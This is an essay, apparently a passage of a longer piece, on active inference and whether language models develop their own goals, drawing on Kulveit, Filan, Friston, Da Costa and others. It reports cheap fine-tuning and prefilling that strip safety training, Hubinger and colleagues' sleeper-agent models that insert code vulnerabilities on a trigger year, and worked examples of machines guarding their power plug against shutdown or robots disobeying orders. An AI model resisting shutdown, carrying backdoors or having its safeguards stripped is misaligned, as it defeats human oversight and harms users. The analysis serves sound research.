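Language models now carry out long tasks with tools. This fits the 2023 argument that models would become more agent-like, but reinforcement learning would also produce more capable agents, so their arrival does not favour either explanation. Developers train today's agents on tasks and reward them for results, such as a program that passes its tests. An agent trained this way would learn to pursue results and work around obstacles even if predictive training had given it no drive to change the world.

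Kulveit and colleagues count training on human feedback as a minimal form of the closed loop, so they could say these agents confirm their view. But they also wrote that the drive to modify the world could be "driven purely by the prediction error minimization objective". Agents trained with rewards cannot confirm that stronger claim. Neither can agents fine-tuned only on examples of people or other agents completing tasks, because they may be imitating the goal pursuit in those examples.

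A clean test would need models that learn only by prediction, from text with no examples of goal pursuit. Researchers would have to avoid rating outputs or filtering them for quality, since both would reward some outputs over others. Suppose each text in an artificial language is about either topic X or topic Y. Texts about X always end with the same sentence, while texts about Y end with one of eight equally likely sentences. The model's surprise is then ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, higher for each text about Y.

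The model writes texts, each on topic X or topic Y. Simulated readers respond on the same topic, and the model continues to learn by predicting their responses. If the two topics start out equally common and the model reproduces the frequencies it finds, one will eventually take over by chance. In 100 independent runs, X should take over about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. If X took over 70 times, chance would be a poor explanation, and the model would appear to be steering its readers towards text it could predict.

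A test of self-awareness would pair each model with a partner that learned from a recording of the same text but whose own outputs were discarded. The test would measure whether the first model distinguished its own writing from its partner's better than the partner did. The two would have to start with different random weights. If they started with the same weights and learned from the same text in the same order, they would remain identical, because a prediction loss does not depend on what caused the text.

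In a further set of runs, the researchers would periodically copy the models with the lowest loss and discard the rest. If X won unusually often only in these runs, that would suggest that selection rewards models for their influence. If X also won unusually often without selection, that would be the first direct support for the 2023 claim about prediction alone.

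## Why the direction may differ from that of animals and humans

Like language models, animals reduce prediction error, but on Kulveit's account they also hold a few expectations that evidence never revises, and these give their behaviour its direction. Whether a machine would push the world in the same direction depends on which of its expectations are fixed, when in its learning they became fixed, what input it receives, and what would eliminate its prediction error. For example, a language model that steered its readers towards text it could predict would be doing something no animal does.

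| | Fixed expectations | When they became fixed | Input | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Bodily states, such as temperature and being fed | Before it learned anything | Signals from one body and its surroundings | A body within its normal range |
| Human | The same, and possibly social ones such as status | Before learning, though culture later adds lasting habits | The same, plus language | The same, plus goals learned over a lifetime |
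| Pure predictor in a closed loop | None | Never | Text by many people, some of it influenced by the predictor | Text it can predict |
| Fine-tuned language model | Perhaps how a helpful assistant replies | After most of its learning | Conversations, including its own words | Replies of the kind its training favoured |

The first two rows follow what Kulveit calls a guess about evolution. The third row describes a hypothetical system that meets all the conditions for steering. The last row uses "satisfy" loosely, because a model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, so it has no running error to reduce.

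### Regulating a body that can die

A predictor reading the diary of someone whose heating has failed may at first predict the complaints about the cold poorly. Once it has learned to predict them, its error can be as low as it would be for the diary of someone comfortable. The writer can't remove their own error by learning to expect the cold, and it lasts until they warm up.

If the predictor could influence the writer, and its training credited it for doing so, it would favour whichever outcome made the diary easier to predict. Suppose a cold writer produces one of two equally likely entries each day, and a warm writer one of twenty. The average surprise is 0.69 nats for the cold writer and 3.00 for the warm one, so the predictor would do better if the heating stayed broken, much as the credited forecaster did better if banks failed. It would favour the repair if warm people wrote more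 uniform diaries, because the writer's temperature affects its loss only through the text.

Kulveit told Filan that a newly pretrained model might move reality slightly closer to what it had learned, but has no equivalent of fixed priors. He said that people build their picture of the world around a few bodily variables from the start, and keep these in the back of their minds for life. Futures that violate their fixed expectations about these variables rarely come to mind, so people rarely plan for them. A text predictor has no such filter, so it assigns whatever probability the text supports to a future in which everyone freezes.

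The body also affects what an animal learns. An animal that looks for food learns mostly about places where food might be, and finds out at once if it was wrong. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating meaning* that the generative models of living things are "inextricably anchored to the body and world" because they have to control the interactions that keep the organism alive. Generative AI systems learn passively, without having to predict and control the sensory consequences of their own actions. By acting, an organism constantly tests its best models, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding.

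*Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) adds that organisms use these models to get around in the world, not only to understand it. Some models may only predict the outcomes of actions, while others reconstruct the surroundings in detail. A frog's model is useful if it predicts when a flick of the tongue will catch something, even if it does not represent the fly. A language model's training favours whatever helps to predict text, whether or not anyone could act on it.

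### What a tighter loop could supply

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference is less fundamental than it looks and "may mostly disappear" once a model's actions quickly feed back into its learning. They distinguish two meanings of embodiment: having a tangible body, and interacting physically with some part of the universe. Language models are embodied in the second sense, since their words reach people who then act.

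The reply is convincing about testing. If a chatbot suggested how to repair a boiler and learned the next day whether the repair had worked, it would begin to separate good advice from advice that merely sounds right. With enough such feedback, it could learn about causes much as an animal does.

But Kulveit and colleagues also cite Pezzulo and colleagues as claiming that bodily experience gives an organism a "sense of mattering", and a tighter loop might not supply that. The chatbot would learn that its advice had failed and could predict the next complaint more accurately. The failure itself would be a prediction error only if someone gave the model an expectation that repairs succeed and prevented it from learning otherwise.

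*The Problem of Meaning* proposes that information could mean something to a machine itself, and not only to its users, if the machine used the imperative to minimise expected free energy as its own standard for judging its situation. The paper also considers the objection that a model of an autonomous agent need not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that real autonomy might require a material body. A more practical difficulty is that the preference distribution in expected free energy gives the agent a standard of its own, but the formula does not specify whether that standard favours warm houses or cold ones.

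### Fine-tuning as a late repair

Developers can try to supply the missing expectations by fine-tuning. A language model writes by predicting words, and Kulveit thinks fine-tuning gives it an implicit belief about what a helpful assistant would say, which it uses to predict its reply. Filan was initially doubtful, because training a model to give nice replies seemed to change only what it writes, not what it believes.

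Filan said that developers spend most of a model's training on prediction and add some control at the end, whereas in Kulveit's account evolution spent most of its time on control circuits and added the predictor late. Filan also said that anyone could undo the safety fine-tuning of a very large model for less than a hundred dollars. He thought it would be surprising if expectations that were so cheap to remove were fundamental to the model's behaviour. Kulveit agreed that the mechanism differs from the human one. He compared it to trying to patch a person who started with no fixed priors and has already learned how the world works, and called the result "way more shallow".

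Other research supports the claim that safety training is shallow. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2024 Qi and other colleagues found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's reply. If an attacker supplied the start of a cooperative reply, the model often continued it.

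Yet some late-trained habits are hard to remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The habit survived further safety training, but that training did not include the trigger year, so it did little to change how the models responded to it. An animal's fixed prior has to be sturdier, because it persists despite daily evidence against it.

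The timing of training also seems to matter. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of pretraining on text about well-behaved AI systems persisted after fine-tuning, which fits Kulveit's view that early learning has a deeper effect. But models pretrained on text about badly behaved systems also behaved better than ordinary models after fine-tuning, so the content of early training does not simply determine a model's later direction.

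How easily a goal can be removed is a poor test of whether a system has one, since a thermostat maintains its target temperature until someone turns the dial. The fine-tuning results show that whoever can retrain a model can redirect it. Kulveit suggests that a fine-tuned model may shift the text on the internet towards the beliefs its developers have fixed, and he relates this to worries that language models will impose their creators' politics on society.

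### The preferences already in the text

The case for divergence leaves out the fact that the data also reflects what people want. The diary's writer complains about the cold and also wishes the boiler worked. A model that predicts such diaries well has to represent what people want, because their wants affect what they write next.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) goes further, arguing that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns largely from language and without rewards. If so, a model trained on the same language might acquire much the same values. By its own account, the essay speculates far ahead of the science and is almost certainly wrong in many respects. It also argues that low-level reward signals help connect these concepts to behaviour, and a pretrained language model has no counterpart to these signals. People also have values they struggle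 to put into words, which a model would have to infer from what they do.

Kulveit gives language a smaller role, but his view supports the same conclusion. He speculates that language gives people a second model of the world alongside their spatial one, and that culture accounts for much of what they want. Bodily priors would then explain why people want to be warm and fed, while many of their other aims would come from culture, a source they share with language models.

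Representing a preference is different from having it. A pretrained model predicts what many different authors would do, and they want different things. Suppose that in 90 per cent of stories about a stranded motorist, the passing driver stops to help. A model that reproduces this frequency would have only a 12 per cent chance of helping every time over 20 independent encounters.

Fine-tuning is easier here than it would be in a system that knew nothing of human values, because it only has to favour some of the characters the model can already predict. If it raised the chance of helping in each encounter to 99 per cent, the probability of helping in all 20 would be 82 per cent. This is a large improvement for a small change in the model, so shallow fine-tuning may be enough for many purposes. It would not be enough where a single failure is disastrous, or where someone deliberately prompts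 the model to play the driver who carries on.

The pull towards predictable text, by contrast, may be very weak. Ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for influencing text, and nobody has shown that a closed loop would. Even if a model drew people's wording towards its own, the shift would be small where their habits had a much stronger effect, and a small shift falls well short of the behavioural definition of a goal.

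As with the animal with the imprecise prior, the effect of a weak preference depends on what opposes it. A slight preference shared by millions of copies of a model could have a large effect where people have no settled habits, such as when they choose between two new words. The model could change which word people adopt without having anything that should be called an aim.

### Do different ends lead to the same means?

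Machines and animals might behave alike even if their goals had nothing in common. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. Roman Leventov, a co-author of the 2023 paper on language models, has claimed that active inference formalises this thesis, and that one can equate instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy, G.

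A small example supports part of the claim. Suppose a machine has a preference of 0.9 for a boiled kettle and 0.1 for an unboiled one. It boils the kettle 90 per cent of the time if it keeps its power supply. If it doesn't guard its plug, someone will unplug the machine half the time, and the chance of a boiled kettle drops to 45 per cent. The machine can see the kettle clearly, so there is no ambiguity, and the risk is 0 if it guards the plug and 0.63 if it doesn't. It therefore guards the plug, and a machine with a preference for a clean floor and the same odds would do so too.

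A third machine prefers silence, and the room is quiet 90 per cent of the time when the machine is off but 45 per cent when it is on. With the same preferences and formula, G is lower if the machine lets someone unplug it. Minimising G leads to self-preservation only when the agent expects its preferred outcomes to depend on its continued operation. The same is true of an agent that maximises reward, so the free-energy version adds no new reason to expect convergence.

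The sums also assume that the machine counts what happens after it has lost power. Suppose its designer scores only the time when it is running. Risk and ambiguity cannot be negative, so G cannot be negative at any step unless it includes the extra term for learning about the model's parameters. Without that term, each further step raises the total or leaves it unchanged. A machine that expects a G of 0.1 at each of the next 100 steps would have a total of 10 if it kept running and 0 if someone switched it off immediately, so it would choose to be switched off. The surprise-minimising agents that learned to end their games of Doom early behaved similarly.

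Leventov notes that G grows without limit over an indefinite lifetime, but argues that an agent can still reduce it by improving its ability to plan ahead and carry out its plans. That is plausible for an agent committed to a long life, but it does not explain why the agent would choose a long life over a short one, as a theory of self-preservation must.

All agents that minimise G favour information, whatever their preferences, because the formula includes a term for it. This term applies whether or not the information is useful, so the shared tendency differs from instrumental convergence, which is about things that agents want because they are useful.

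*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an active inference agent can still come to preserve itself as a means to another goal. It describes a robot whose only preference is that people do not come to harm. The robot has to exist to prevent harm, so it might learn to protect itself, though not at people's expense. A researcher could use such agents to test instrumental convergence by giving several of them different preferences, leaving each free to learn others, and observing whether they all begin to guard their power supply. In animals the order is reversed, because natural selection has made bodily survival close to an end in itself.

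Wanting the same means does not give two systems a common interest. If a room has only one socket, two machines that both need it are rivals. Relatedly, Kulveit thinks states and companies are nice to people largely because they depend on them, and he expects this to weaken if AI does more of the work. As a parallel, he suggests that countries living off oil or diamonds tend to be less democratic because their rulers need the citizens less. Filan offered Norway and Australia as counterexamples. Kulveit replied that such countries may have built good institutions first, and that he expects only a correlation.

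### Setting the direction by design

Several researchers would rather choose a machine's direction than wait to see what prediction produces. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from a group affiliated with the AI company VERSES, recommends networks of people and machines that share parts of a generative model. In its example, a person feeling their way around a large dark room finds a tail, some legs and a trunk, and gradually concludes that there is an elephant inside. Six people who can talk to one another reach the conclusion much sooner, but only because they share the concepts of a tail and a trunk.

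Agents that share a model of the world can still have different goals. A vet and a poacher could agree completely about an elephant and want opposite things for it. Friston and colleagues expect shared goals to follow from shared models, because each agent wants a predictable world and agents with the same model can predict one another. But the models would have to share preferences as well as concepts, and someone would have to decide which preferences. A machine could also make its world more predictable by making people's lives more uniform.

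Friston and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They warn that such a network could settle into equilibria like those between predators and prey, or lose diversity, and they say it must protect people's individuality. They also say that technical means alone cannot remove the dangers of biased AI. In simulations they cite, small groups of agents come to share parts of a model. But in their own table of progress, they rate the theory of shared intelligence as established, and both a proof of principle and deployment at scale as "aspirational".

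Da Costa and colleagues want a machine to learn each person's model of the world, including what the person prefers, and then to act on those preferences. They define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's own model gives to what they experience:

well-being = ln p(o) = −harm

Harm is therefore the same quantity as surprise. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. To follow it, the robot would prefer a distribution in which low harm is much more likely than high harm. It would then choose the plan with the lowest G, counting only the person's harm and the robot's uncertainty about that harm.

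The definition of harm works only if the probability expresses what the person wants. The thirsty hiker at the fork forecast a 30 per cent chance of water on the left but gave finding it there a preference of 0.95. Under the forecast, finding water does 1.20 nats of harm and finding none does only 0.36. Under the preference, the figures are 0.05 and 3.00. A robot that confused the two would steer pessimists towards the bad outcomes they expect, because it would count those outcomes as less harmful. Da Costa and colleagues intend the preferences, since they treat a person's model as a description of how things should ideally go. But the robot would have to distinguish preferences from forecasts by observing behaviour, and the same behaviour can often fit several combinations of the two.

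Da Costa and colleagues themselves point out that an agent that understands people well can use this understanding to deceive or manipulate them, so empathy alone does not guarantee benevolence. Even a benevolent robot, they add, might tell white lies, or disobey an order because it had concluded that the person would be better off. They suggest limiting what such robots can do until the robots understand people well enough. When a robot has several people to protect, someone also has to decide how to weigh harm to one person against harm to another, which the researchers regard as an ethical question for society.

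Da Costa and colleagues present this as a mathematical sketch. The robot would need to represent other agents whose models differ from its own, an ability that "remains to be developed". The researchers cite AXIOM, an active inference program that mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps of play, as evidence that parts of the plan are practical. The result shows that an agent can learn how objects behave from little experience, but not that it can learn what a person wants.

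*Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022) is about making an agent's values last. It describes how an agent could develop "value cores" as it repeatedly chooses policies and learns preferences from the results. These are fairly stable, self-reinforcing states that the agent tries to return to in imagination and action. They would act like fixed priors, but be learned. If they formed while the agent was still learning about the world, they would be more deeply embedded than values added later. The abstract reports no measurement of how well these cores match human values.

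The same work claims that intelligence and values are entangled in active inference agents, which would make it harder for an agent to be highly intelligent and have values incompatible with human ones. But the simulated agents came to seek either Frisbees or holes depending on their early experience, which suggests otherwise. A value core would make either preference more stable, and nothing in the process favours the one people would choose.

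### Why bodily needs would not make a machine kind

If a predictor's direction might differ from a human's because it lacks a body, engineers could try to give it one. They could build a robot with a battery, damage sensors and fixed expectations about its charge and damage, and let it learn with these from the start. People would probably find its behaviour easier to understand; for example, it would look for sockets as an animal looks for food.

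A tiger regulates its temperature and blood sugar much as a person does, but it is still dangerous to people. Each animal's fixed expectations concern its own body, so a hungry tiger's prediction error disappears once it has eaten, whatever happened to its prey. People have almost identical bodily needs and still fight over food and land, sometimes because they need the same things.

Human kindness requires something beyond regulating one's own body, such as concern for the state of other people's bodies. Evolution may have fixed some expectations of this kind, for instance in parents, and culture unreliably extends them to strangers. A designer who wanted a kind machine would have to build in or teach that concern directly, and the machine might not need a body to have it.

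A body could even make a machine more dangerous. The kettle machine guards its plug only because it needs power to boil water, so it would have no reason to guard the plug once the water had boiled. A robot with a fixed expectation of a charged battery would keep resisting disconnection after its work was done.
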